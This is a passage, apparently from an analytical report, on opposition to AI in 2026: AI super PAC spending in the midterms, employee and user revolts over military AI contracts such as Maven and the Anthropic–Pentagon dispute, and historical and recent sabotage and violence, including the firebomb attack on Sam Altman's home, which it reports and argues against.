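*AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections. Leading the Future and Public First accounted for most of it, spending $50.7 million in the primaries alone. Through June, 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future had backed had won their primaries and one had lost, while Public First Action had backed candidates in 11 races and only Bores had lost.

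Those records are weak evidence of what the money achieved, because most of the candidates were likely to win anyway. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, calls such spending a "back the winners" strategy, in which a group gives fairly small sums to safe candidates to reward loyalty and improve its win rate.

The networks did much worse in the competitive general elections. The table lists the main races in which *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) found money from either network.

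| Race | Network and sum | Whom it backed | Result in November |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future, $4.1 million | Darline Graham (Republican) | Lost |
| North Carolina, 1st District | Leading the Future, $509,000 in the primary | Laurie Buckhout (Republican) | Lost |
| Alabama, 2nd District | Public First, $960,000 in the primary | Rhett Marques (Republican) | Lost |
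| Colorado, 8th District | Public First, $600,000 | Opponents of Gabe Evans (Republican) | Evans lost |
| Nebraska, Senate | Public First, $263,000 in the primary | Pete Ricketts (Republican) | Won |

Stan puts the South Carolina sum at $4.8 million. White's widely quoted totals, such as $74.7 million spent on the losing side of competitive races, combine AI with cryptocurrency, so they don't measure AI spending alone. Cryptocurrency groups spent $64 million of that $74.7 million in Ohio, where they failed to keep Sherrod Brown from returning to the Senate.

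Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts," but its own record makes that hard to accept in full. It had also backed losing Republicans, and its only successes in this table were wins by a Republican incumbent in Nebraska and a Democrat in Colorado.

The results in the table track party much more closely than views on AI. Four of the five Republicans lost, regardless of which network was involved or which side it took. Democrats also won Senate seats where AI groups had spent little or nothing. AI groups spent $81,000 in Kansas, and White lists $1.4 million from cryptocurrency groups in Texas but none from AI groups. A national swing that large would have beaten most of these Republicans even if AI had not been unpopular.

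AI as an issue may still have contributed to the swing. Annie Andrews called her opponent, Graham, "Data Center Darline." *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) argues that anger over data centers helped shape key races. In *Big Tech's Millions Backfired in the Midterms*, published in In These Times, two organizers credit several wins to candidates' refusal of technology money. However, the organizers had campaigned for that result, and voters ranked several other issues above AI. A proper estimate would compare Republicans who had AI money with similar Republicans who did not, but nobody seems to have published one.

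### A quieter campaign

Leading the Future became much more cautious after the Bores race. In March 2026 it planned to spend $125 million on the midterms, according to Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026). All AI super PACs together ended up spending $79 million on federal seats, though the planned $125 million may have included state races and other advertising. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million unspent. A few days before the vote, Sledge (2026) calculated in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general elections.

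Fear of a backlash probably accounts for a good part of the retreat. Campaign finance experts told Sledge that the groups had realized how unpopular AI had become. Cedar News' *Losing donors and under fire, AI industry super PAC retreats* (2026) quotes an anonymous Democratic fundraiser who said of Leading the Future, "They're trying to hide right now." Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Electoral strategy could also explain the choice of safe seats, because most congressional seats are safe and a group that wants friends in both parties has good reason to spend in primaries and stay out of fights over which party controls Congress. But that doesn't explain why Leading the Future left so much money unspent or why Altman declared the effort a failure.

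The AI industry's super PACs have said little about AI in their advertisements from the start. Before the March primary in Texas, American Mission, the Republican arm of Leading the Future, spent about $372,000 on an advertisement that called Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior." Texas Tribune (2026) noted that it never explicitly mentioned AI. The Tech Oversight Project, a critic of the industry, collected more than 175 advertisements by AI super PACs, and researchers found that most did not discuss AI as an issue. Leading the Future also routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of Sledge's analysis. A watchdog alleges that this broke disclosure rules.

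Most voters who saw these advertisements therefore had little way of knowing that AI investors had paid for them. Opponents tried to tell them. QuitGPT, which organized a ChatGPT boycott, brought together more than 50 groups in a campaign called *Bleeding the Future* to ask candidates to refuse Leading the Future's money.

No published study appears to have tested how voters react when they learn that AI companies or their executives are funding a candidate. In a simple experiment, researchers could show people the same advertisement with and without the donors' names. They could also compare AI donors with oil companies or trade unions, since voters may dislike all large donors equally. For now, the belief that AI money hurts candidates rests on Bores's rise in the polls, campaigners' accounts and the donors' own behavior. If donors stop spending because they hold this belief, they are responding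 to anticipated backlash, whether or not voters would have punished the candidates.

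## Military AI contracts and revolts by staff and users

Employees and customers who dislike an AI company's politics can resign or cancel their subscriptions at any time, without waiting for an election, a permit hearing or a judge's ruling. Military contracts have led to the best-known attempts to pressure companies this way, by Google's staff in 2018 and ChatGPT's users in 2026.

### Project Maven

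In 2017 Google agreed to work on Project Maven, a US Defense Department program that used AI to analyze video from military drones. Google's software would flag objects such as vehicles and people for human analysts. The company expected the contract to be controversial. That September Fei-Fei Li, then the chief AI scientist of its cloud business, advised colleagues to "avoid at ALL COSTS any mention or implication of AI" in publicity about it, according to emails the New York Times later obtained. Many employees learned of the work only in early 2018, from colleagues or the press.

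About 4,000 Google employees signed a letter asking chief executive Sundar Pichai to cancel Project Maven, the company's AI contract with the Pentagon, and promise that Google would never build "warfare technology." They made up roughly 5% of the workforce, and only about a dozen people resigned. Yet on June 1, 2018, the head of the cloud business told staff that Google would not renew the contract when it ended the following year.

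Google could afford to give up the contract, which it valued at $9 million, because its annual revenue was more than $100 billion. Leaked emails showed, however, that managers hoped the work would grow to $250 million a year. Experienced AI researchers were scarce and rivals were eager to hire them, so Google was probably responding less to the dozen resignations than to the prospect of many more.

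Pi and colleagues cite Maven as an example of employee protests halting a company's contracts. The protests ended Google's part in the program, but the Pentagon continued it with other contractors, including the data analysis company Palantir.

### What became of Google's principles

A week after the decision, Pichai published AI principles in which Google pledged not to design or deploy AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. Google said it would keep working with the military in other areas. That October it withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would comply with the principles.

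In February 2025 Google deleted its list of prohibited AI uses. Two senior executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, explained that there was a global competition for AI leadership and that companies and democratic governments should work together on AI that supports national security. By December, Google's Gemini was available on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for AI models.

The staff had won a promise, but management could withdraw it without asking anyone, and it lasted less than seven years. Employees would have had to organize again to defend it, this time at a company that had cut 12,000 jobs in 2023.

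### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

GenAI.mil was also where the 2026 dispute began. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives a detailed and largely undisputed account of it. US defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 Anthropic won a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. That fall, the Pentagon said Anthropic had to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude to put it on the platform. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

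On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic's Dario Amodei that the department had "many other vendors to choose from." He gave the company three days to agree to supply Claude without restrictions. If it refused, he would either label it a supply chain risk and shut it out of government work, or invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to comply. The threats are hard to reconcile, since the first treats Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treats it as essential.

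Amodei refused on February 26. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. About an hour later Hegseth declared that no military contractor could do any business with the company. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement the same day. Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on March 3, yet the next morning one of his under secretaries wrote to Amodei about the contract, "I think we are very close here."

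The courts have disagreed about the government's motive. On August 27 the district court found that officials had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticizing them, and it set aside one designation. On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation, made under a broader 2018 law. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that the majority thought the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the court to agree.

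Hegseth was right that he had alternatives. By September, the Pentagon was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Claude by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

These measures make it riskier for other companies to yield to staff who oppose a military contract, because executives now have to consider how the government might penalize them as well as how many engineers might leave. Google faced no comparable government penalty when it left Maven. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented from the appeals court's ruling, warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or "risk being designated a national security threat."

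In March, employees of OpenAI and Google protested by filing a brief supporting Anthropic, their employers' competitor, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. They signed it in a personal capacity, so it did not commit either company.

### The boycott of ChatGPT

Users reacted to OpenAI's agreement within a day. Fortune's *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* (2026) describes users leaving over the Pentagon contract. The best early figures are in Lee's *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (2026), an analysis by the app data company Sensor Tower. Shopifreaks' *ChatGPT uninstalls jump 132% year over year in April* (2026) relays Sensor Tower's figures for the next two months.

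| What Sensor Tower measured | Dates in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|
| US removals of the ChatGPT app | February 28 | Up 295% in a day |
| US removals of the ChatGPT app | February 28–March 3 | Three times the average of the previous 30 days |
| Removals of the ChatGPT app | March | Up 413% from a year earlier |
| Removals of the ChatGPT app | April | Up 132% from a year earlier |
| US downloads of ChatGPT | February 28 and March 1 | Down 13%, then a further 5% |
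| US downloads of Claude | February 27 and 28 | Up 37%, then a further 51% |
| Claude's subscription revenue through its app | February 27 and 28 | Up 28%, then a further 25% |

The boycott's most famous number was the 295% rise in removals of the ChatGPT app, but Sensor Tower did not publish the starting level, so the share of users who deleted the app is unknown. The number of daily ChatGPT users in the United States fell by 13% on Saturday, February 28, and by another 5% on Sunday. Yet it was only 2% lower than the week before, which suggests that much of the fall was an ordinary weekend dip. Worldwide, daily use rose 3% on Monday.

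Switching from ChatGPT to Claude was easy because the two did much the same work and Anthropic had recently added a way to import a user's saved information from another chatbot. On March 2, Claude had more US downloads than ChatGPT for the first time. But ChatGPT's mobile audience was still 60 times as large as Claude's, so Anthropic could gain many users without OpenAI losing a large share of its own.

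Removals stayed high for at least two months, though the annual comparison exaggerates the boycott's effect if more people had the app installed than a year earlier. Any longer effect is difficult to find. Nolan (2026), in *ChatGPT’s market share is slipping as Google and rivals close the gap*, reported that ChatGPT was already losing ground to Gemini and other rivals in early February. Apptopia's *GenAI Chatbots* (2026) found that ChatGPT's share of US daily app users rose in June for the first time in eleven months, although its daily users fell 1.7%. The decline in share therefore began about half a year before the boycott and ended about three months after it.

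Anthropic's gain lasted longer, but the dispute accounts for only part of it. Indagari, a company that analyzes card payments by about 28 million US consumers, found that paid subscriptions to Claude more than doubled in early 2026. EMARKETER's *Claude's paid subscriber surge reveals competitive shift in consumer AI* reports that the steepest rise came between late January and the end of February, so most of that rise came before OpenAI signed its contract. The article also attributes the growth to new products and viral marketing. By late June, Claude had about 75% more paying customers than in January, according to Indagari data reported in The Next Web's *Claude is winning over paying consumers in a market ChatGPT has owned* (2026). That is less than the doubling reported in the spring, so some new subscribers may have left, or Indagari may have measured something slightly different.

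### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI amended its Pentagon agreement on March 2, two days after ChatGPT uninstalls surged. Sam Altman admitted, "We shouldn't have rushed to get this out on Friday," according to eWeek's *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge 295% After OpenAI Accepts Pentagon Contract*. He later called the deal "opportunistic and sloppy."

OpenAI published excerpts from its Pentagon contract in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The original contract let the Pentagon use OpenAI's models "for all lawful purposes." It barred the models from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy already required human control. An amendment added that the Pentagon would not intentionally use the models for domestic surveillance of Americans, and that this ruled out deliberately tracking them with commercially acquired personal data. OpenAI also said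 that military intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a new agreement to use its services.

The clause on commercial data is the most substantial change. The Defense Intelligence Agency had bought Americans' location data without a warrant, and the Pentagon's lawyers considered this legal. A contract that allowed every lawful use could therefore have let the Pentagon use a model to search such data.

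The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026) argues that the words "intentionally" and "deliberate" leave a large gap. American agencies have long collected Americans' messages while monitoring foreigners, and call this "incidental" collection. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, told The Intercept that the language was "no guardrail at all." Carson runs Public First Action, which Anthropic helps fund, but Alan Rozenshtein, a former Justice Department lawyer, was also critical and said OpenAI could settle the matter only by releasing the contract. Transformer's *OpenAI's Pentagon red lines are a mirage* had called the company's original assurances about surveillance "misleading at best."

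OpenAI's best defense is that it relies on more than contract wording. It says it runs the models in the cloud on its own terms, applies its own safety filters and keeps security-cleared employees involved. Anthropic's two limits were purely contractual, according to the district court, and the company had no technical means of enforcing them. OpenAI's controls might therefore restrain the Pentagon more than Anthropic's limits did, though Altman reportedly told staff that Hegseth would have the final say over how the military used the technology.

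On paper, OpenAI made a real but narrow concession on surveillance. It kept the contract, and the published amendment did not change the terms on weapons. Without the full text, outsiders can't tell how binding the new language is. The influence of departing users also can't be separated from that of the lawyers, journalists and OpenAI staff who were asking questions that weekend.

### Project Nimbus

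A client can also plan for a revolt before signing. In 2021 Israel awarded Google and Amazon Project Nimbus, a cloud computing contract worth about $1.2 billion. That year a lawyer at Israel's finance ministry told reporters that the contract did not allow the companies to cut off service in response to a boycott. In October 2025 the Guardian, working with the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that the terms also barred the companies from restricting Israel's access, even if Israel broke their usual rules on use, and set financial penalties for doing so. Google has said that Nimbus is not aimed at classified or military work related to weapons or intelligence, and that the ministries using it agree to Google's terms of service.

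Employees began protesting in 2021, when about 400 people at the two companies signed an anonymous letter against the contract. In April 2024, some Google employees held sit-ins at the company's offices in New York and California. Google fired about 50 people, according to the organizers, and the contract continued.

Microsoft, which is not part of Nimbus, cut off some services to an Israeli military intelligence unit in September 2025, after the Guardian reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft's staff had been protesting its work for Israel for months, but the company credited the Guardian's reporting for its decision. The contrast with Nimbus suggests that the contract's terms may matter in practice, though Google's management had also become much less tolerant of protest than it was in 2018.

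The clause, which made leaving expensive, is strong evidence that Israel thought a backlash from staff or customers might one day persuade a supplier to leave. By accepting the clause, Google and Amazon gave up some of their freedom to yield to such pressure. Employees who want to stop a contract like this have their best chance before the company signs it, when they may not know about it.

### When exit binds

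Organizations drop AI projects for many reasons besides protest. *To Build or Not to Build?* (Chappidi and Singh, 2026) reviews research and reporting on abandoned systems, examines real cases, and identifies factors including high costs, poor data, weak performance and changed priorities, as well as resistance from employees and users. Maven is famous partly because Google's reason for dropping it was so visible, and it would be a mistake to treat it as typical.

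Quitting works best as a protest when the company can't easily replace the people who might leave. A dozen resignations worried Google in 2018 because competitors wanted to hire its staff. The same number would matter less at a company that was cutting jobs, unless they included a few researchers it couldn't do without.

Customer revolts depend most on a good substitute. ChatGPT's users could move to Claude in minutes and lose little, whereas Londoners who depended on Uber signed petitions to protect it. But the client can switch too. The Pentagon replaced Google on Maven and then replaced Anthropic, so a revolt at one company can keep it out of a military program without stopping the program. To stop it, opponents would need staff at most of the capable suppliers to refuse together, and the brief by OpenAI and Google employees fell far short of that.

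The demand also has to be clear enough for outsiders to see whether the company has met it. Google's employees asked it to leave one contract, and anyone could check that it had. Many of ChatGPT's critics wanted a guarantee against mass surveillance. OpenAI could respond with a written assurance, but nobody outside the company could verify that it was being kept.

Even where all these conditions hold, a company is much more likely to give up a $9 million contract than a line of business it depends on. Google's managers had hoped Maven would grow into such a business. If the same 4,000 people had signed the letter five years later, with hundreds of millions of dollars a year at stake, the protest might well have failed.

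## Sabotage and violence, from machine breaking to attacks over AI

Small groups have sometimes attacked a technology or the people behind it. English workers broke machines on a large scale in the early 19th century, when most of them could not vote. In April 2026, attackers in two American cities targeted the homes of an AI executive and a councilor who supported a data center, although opponents of AI had many peaceful ways to act, such as lobbying a council or resigning from an AI company.

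### The Luddites

Framework knitters, who made stockings on hand-operated frames, began breaking frames in Nottinghamshire in March 1811. They objected to how some employers used the frames, not to the machine itself, which their trade had used for two centuries. These employers made shoddy stockings, hired people who had served no apprenticeship and paid less than the customary rate. War with France had closed export markets, and bread was expensive. The knitters signed letters in the name of an invented leader, Ned Ludd. They often spared the frames of employers who paid properly, but still broke about 1,000 frames in the first year.

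The movement spread north in 1812. In Yorkshire the croppers, skilled men who finished woolen cloth with heavy hand shears, attacked machines that could replace them entirely. Crowds in Lancashire and Cheshire attacked power looms.

Parliament made frame breaking punishable by death in March 1812. The government sent about 12,000 troops to the affected counties, more than Wellington had taken to Portugal in 1808, as Eric Hobsbawm (1952) pointed out in *The Machine Breakers*. Trials at York in January 1813 ended in 17 hangings, three of them for the murder of a mill owner. The last large attack, on a lace factory in Loughborough, came in 1816.

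Hobsbawm called this "collective bargaining by riot." The phrase fits the knitters, who wanted better terms that an employer could grant while keeping the frames. Some Nottingham employers raised pay for a time, but a bill to regulate the trade, which passed the House of Commons in 1812, failed in the Lords.

The croppers needed the machines to disappear, but the machines spread. In *The Making of the English Working Class*, E. P. Thompson (1963) cites figures showing that the number of mechanical shears in Yorkshire rose from about 100 in 1806 to 1,462 in 1817. Those dates are too far apart to show whether the attacks delayed the machines by a year or two, but the increase rules out a lasting halt.

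### Captain Swing

Farm laborers had more success, at least against the machines. Their main winter work was threshing, or beating the grain out of the harvested crop, and threshing machines took it away when they had little other work. Wages were already low, and many families depended on parish relief. Riots began in Kent in late August 1830 and had spread across much of southern and eastern England by December. Laborers broke machines, set fires and gathered in crowds to demand higher pay. Farmers received threatening letters signed "Captain Swing," an invented name.

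In *Captain Swing* (1969), Hobsbawm and George Rudé counted 387 threshing machines destroyed. The rioters killed nobody, but the courts tried 1,976 people and sentenced 252 to death. The government hanged 19 of them and shipped another 481 people to Australia.

In *Rage Against the Machines* (2020), Bruno Caprettini and Hans-Joachim Voth tested whether threshing machines caused the unrest. They searched newspapers for farm advertisements that mentioned one, worked out which parish each machine was in, and compared the locations with a record of the riots. Parishes with machines had more riots.

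That comparison could mislead if farmers happened to buy machines in places that were tense for other reasons, so Caprettini and Voth also used the share of heavy soil in each parish. Heavy soil suited wheat, the crop for which threshing machines were most useful, and it long predated the anger over machines. Parishes with more heavy soil also had more riots. The effect was weaker where laborers could find other work and stronger where enclosure, the conversion of common land to private farms, had already made them poorer.

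The soil test works only if heavy soil led to riots solely through machines. That is open to some doubt, because growing wheat also affected how much work a parish offered in each season. But the two comparisons agree, and the rioters' choice of targets is consistent with them, so the machines were very probably a major cause. If the finding about other work carries over to AI, a wave of job losses would provoke much more unrest in a weak labor market than in a strong one.

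The evidence that the riots slowed the adoption of machines is less rigorous. Hobsbawm and Rudé concluded that threshing machines did not return on the old scale for years, and judged Swing the most effective machine-breaking movement of the century. Some magistrates had advised farmers to stop using the machines, until Lord Melbourne, the home secretary, rebuked those magistrates in December 1830. But labor in the south was so cheap that a threshing machine saved a farmer little, and some farmers did not mind losing theirs. Mill owners in Yorkshire had far more to gain from mechanical shears. As with nuclear power, opposition did the most harm to a technology whose owners had only a weak commercial reason to keep using it.

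The riots also affected national politics. Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck (2015), in *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, counted the riots within ten kilometers of each of 244 English constituencies. Constituencies with more riots nearby elected more supporters of parliamentary reform in 1831, as frightened voters made a concession. The resulting Reform Act of 1832 gave the vote to many middle-class men but not to farm laborers, and two years later Parliament made poor relief harsher.

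### The firebomb at Sam Altman's home

At about 4 a.m. on April 10, 2026, a man threw a firebomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and set an outside gate on fire. Less than an hour later, security guards at OpenAI's headquarters confronted a man who was threatening to burn the building down. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Spring, Texas. Nobody was hurt.

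Federal prosecutors allege that the Texas man accused in the attack on OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home traveled to California to kill him. *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes a document police found on the man that advocated killing the chief executives of AI companies and their investors, listed names and supposed addresses, and asked others to join him. According to the criminal complaint, as quoted in OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026), he also wrote about AI's risk to humanity and "our impending extinction." His stated motive was existential risk, and the published accounts of the complaint do not mention jobs or electricity bills.

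The federal charges are attempted destruction of property with explosives, which carries 5 to 20 years in prison, and possession of an unregistered firearm, which legally includes firebombs. California has also charged him with eight offenses, including two counts of attempted murder, according to Courthouse News' *Suspect accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's home*. A judge ordered him held without bail, and in May he pleaded not guilty to the state charges.

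His public defender, Diamond Ward, called the case a "property crime, at best," PBS reported. She says he had publicly advocated peaceful measures against the dangers of AI and was suffering from acute psychosis at the time. By July the court had heard that he has a diagnosis that could qualify him for diversion, which means treatment instead of prosecution, but the defense was not seeking it at that stage. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that on July 8 a judge scheduled the preliminary hearing for August 19, when prosecutors must show they have enough evidence for a trial.

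Police have also looked into whether he had help. *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that in June they were trying to identify a young woman who had phoned his hotel two days before the attack to ask for a late checkout. The call is weak evidence of a conspiracy.

The FBI called the attack planned and targeted, while the defense blames mental illness. Both could be right, since a person in a psychotic state can still make a plan and buy a ticket. The court will have to decide what he intended and how responsible he was, which are separate questions from whether AI is dangerous.

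### The shots at Ron Gibson's home

Four days before the attack on Altman's home, someone fired 13 shots soon after midnight at the front door of Ron Gibson, a member of the Indianapolis City-County Council. Gibson and his eight-year-old son were inside, and neither was hit. The attacker left a note on the doorstep that read "NO DATA CENTERS."

The previous Wednesday, Gibson had spoken at a meeting of the city's Metropolitan Development Commission in favor of rezoning land in the Martindale-Brightwood neighborhood for a data center. According to CBS News' *Indianapolis city councilor says his home was shot at 13 times*, the crowd booed him, and most people there stood up to show they disapproved of the project. The commission approved it anyway, leaving the decision to the full council.

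Police called the shooting an isolated, targeted incident, and the FBI joined the investigation. Police had not identified a suspect when they described the case that April. The note strongly suggests the motive, but this is still an inference because nobody has been charged.

Axios' *City-County Councilor Ron Gibson stands by data center after shooting* (2026) reports that Gibson still supported the data center after the attack. He said the attack "will not deter me," Mirror Indy reported. Metrobloks, the developer, called the violence unacceptable, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Shooter fires at home of Indianapolis city-county councilor* (2026).

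Protect Martindale-Brightwood, a neighborhood group fighting the project, condemned the shooting the same day and said it had no connection with the note. The group had good reason to respond quickly, because most of the people at the commission's meeting had just shown that they agreed with it, and the shooting gave supporters of the data center a chance to change the subject.

Opponents then made progress by ordinary means. Hedrick's *Indianapolis Leaders Consider Data Center Halt* (2026) reports that in July the council's president, Maggie Lewis, planned to propose a moratorium on new data centers so that the city could study their effects. The development commission had rejected the idea earlier that month. Indianapolis Business Journal's *Data centers fuel campaigns against incumbent Indy councilors* (2026) reports that organizers with the Black Church Coalition had warned Gibson and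 others in April to expect a fight at the next election. Lewis had condemned the shooting, and there is no sign that it led to her proposal, which was much more likely a response to the residents who filled the meetings.

By September, officials outside Indianapolis were reporting threats, and police were arresting residents at public meetings about data centers, according to *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats* (Gliha and Freeman, 2026). Counting the arrests and threats together would make the opposition look more dangerous than it is, because a resident who refuses to stop talking when their time is up has not threatened anyone.

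### Robotaxis and reluctant workers

Crowds have damaged self-driving taxis more often than they have attacked people who work in AI. In February 2024 a crowd in San Francisco's Chinatown burned an empty car belonging to Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Google's parent. Protesters in Los Angeles burned several more in June 2025, and Waymo suspended service in part of the city. But those protests were about immigration raids. The cars were an easy target, and some protesters may have disliked their cameras, so the fires are poor evidence of opposition to AI.

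The damage did not drive Waymo out of San Francisco. It was still operating there in July 2026, when dozens of its cars blocked streets after the Independence Day fireworks, ABC7 San Francisco reported. Its rival Cruise lost far more through an accident and the regulatory action that followed. In October 2023 a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian who had been thrown into its path by another car. California suspended the company's permits three weeks later, saying that Cruise had withheld information about the crash, and in December 2024 its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the service.

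Some surveys suggest that sabotage is also common in offices. In 2025 the AI company Writer and the research firm Workplace Intelligence surveyed 1,600 American office workers, half of them executives. Of the non-executives, 31% said they were sabotaging their company's AI strategy.

That figure depends on a very loose definition of sabotage. It included employees who refused to use AI tools or take training, deliberately produced poor work with AI, or put company information into AI tools their employer had not approved. People in the last group may have broken a security rule out of enthusiasm for AI. Only part of the 31% committed sabotage in the ordinary sense. Writer sells AI software and advice to large companies, so it benefits when executives worry that their AI projects are going wrong.

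Quiet refusal to use AI tools may still matter more to AI companies than burned cars do. It is closer to exit than to Luddism. Employees can ignore a tool without breaking the law, and if enough of them do, their employer may not renew the contract.

### What violence does to a movement

The best-known evidence that violence is a poor strategy comes from Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan's *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), which compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that tried to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or win independence. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and violent ones 26%. The gap may partly reflect circumstances, because people are more likely to take up arms where peaceful protest is hopeless. The finding also may not apply to opponents of a data center, who have none of these aims.

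Research on American protest is closer to the case of AI. Omar Wasow (2020), in *Agenda Seeding*, studied Black-led protests between 1960 and 1972. In counties near nonviolent protests, the Democratic share of the presidential vote rose by 1.6 to 2.5 percentage points. To isolate the effect of violence, he used rainfall in April 1968, which kept people off the streets in some cities after the murder of Martin Luther King Jr. He estimated that violent protest shifted between 1.5 and 7.9% of white voters toward the Republicans that November. News coverage had turned from civil rights to crime and disorder.

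Violence doesn't always have this effect. *Can Violent Protest Change Local Policy Support?* (Ryan Enos, Aaron Kaufman and Melissa Sands, 2019) compares votes on ballot measures before and after the 1992 Los Angeles riot. Support for spending on public schools rose among both Black and white voters. Many people in a liberal city seem to have seen the riot as a sign of a real grievance. Something similar may have happened in England's 1831 election, although fear of something worse probably mattered more.

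Extremists may also make moderates look reasonable by comparison. In *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022), Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg describe two online experiments in which 2,772 people read about animal rights and climate movements with or without a faction that used radical tactics. They report that the radical faction's tactics made people more willing to support the moderate one. But the participants read about clearly separate groups, while voters who hear about an attack over AI may not know or care which organization the suspect belonged to.

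These results don't settle the matter for AI, and none of the studies concerned an attempt to kill an executive. Riots involve many people, so officials may reasonably take them as a sign of wide discontent, whereas a lone attack shows only that one person was willing to use violence. Such an attack therefore does most of the political damage that violence does to a cause, while giving officials very little evidence of wide discontent. Most opponents of AI already have public opinion on their side, so they have more to lose than the laborers of 1830 had.

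### What violence does to a developer

Violence can raise a developer's costs even when it repels the public. In Britain in the early 2000s, a few campaigners against animal experiments used threats and attacks. In January 2004 the University of Cambridge gave up a planned center for research on monkeys, citing rising costs, including security. That summer the University of Oxford lost the main contractor for its own animal laboratory, but with firm government support it opened the building in 2008. Parliament also passed new criminal penalties for intimidating companies connected to animal research.

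Intimidation seems to work best against people who are peripheral to a project and can easily leave it, such as a contractor with other customers. The murders at Lemóniz and the destruction of Monsanto's field trials are less clear evidence that violence works, because voters and supermarkets were also turning against those projects.

Altman is central to OpenAI, which can easily afford guards. The company kept building more powerful models after April. Altman's remark in July about pacing development came just after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, which explains the remark far better than the fire at his gate three months earlier.

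Local officials are more exposed. A part-time councilor has no security staff and gains little personally from a data center. Some might vote no or decline to run again out of fear. Others might meet developers in private to avoid an angry crowd, and such secrecy has already made opposition to data centers angrier. Gibson is not publicly known to have done any of this, but his is only one case, and officials who give in to threats rarely say so.

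Violence also gives governments a reason to treat a movement as a threat, as the British government did when it sent hundreds of laborers to Australia for breaking farm machinery. The US attorney in San Francisco, Craig Missakian, said prosecutors would treat the attack on Altman's home as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed that its purpose was to change public policy. His warning applied to one defendant, but officials who want to discredit peaceful critics could extend the terrorism label to them.

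### Whether a forecast is to blame

If Moreno-Gama wrote the document police found, he took the idea of human extinction from a public debate that included scientists, campaigners and AI executives, including Altman. It is fair to ask whether those who warn of catastrophe share responsibility for what he is accused of doing.

Belief that AI is dangerous is close to useless for predicting who will be violent. Judging by The Argument's poll, tens of millions of Americans think AI is likely to drive humanity extinct, and almost none of them have attacked anyone. A frightening forecast may still move a rare individual to violence. People's reactions to a warning also don't show whether the danger is real, since a flood warning could cause panic or leave everyone calm whether or not it was correct.

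Incitement has a narrower meaning under the Supreme Court's 1969 ruling in *Brandenburg v. Ohio*. American governments may punish speech that advocates breaking the law only if it is intended to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to do so. Predicting that AI may kill people and then asking for a treaty or a safety law falls far short of that standard. The document that prosecutors describe is a different kind of speech because it called for killings and named people.

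Critics of the warnings argue that if a few companies really are about to kill everyone, violence against those companies looks like self-defense, whatever the speaker recommends. This reasoning fails even for someone who accepts the premise and sets aside the moral rule against murder. Several companies are building advanced AI, each with thousands of staff, and none depends on one person, so killing an executive would leave the models and the competition in place. It would also make governments less willing to listen to people who share the killer's fear, most of whom think only governments can slow AI down.

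People who issue warnings have some control over how listeners interpret them. They can condemn violence before an attack as well as after it, criticize decisions without treating individual executives as murderers, and avoid sharing private addresses. They can also tell frightened people what lawful actions they can take, which research on fear appeals also supports.

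## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Opponents kept most genetically modified crops out of Europe and stopped three of four nuclear power stations before they ran commercially. Uber kept its business, and AI executives still warn of catastrophe while building more powerful models. The table lists features that might explain these different results. "Stopped" means the developer gave up the project in that place, "delayed" means it lost time, "changed" means it went ahead on different terms, and "unaffected" means opposition made no visible difference. Results for AI are as of early December 2026.

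| | GM crops in Europe | Nuclear power | Uber | AI leaders' warnings | US data centers | Overriding state AI laws | Military AI contracts | Machine breaking and attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
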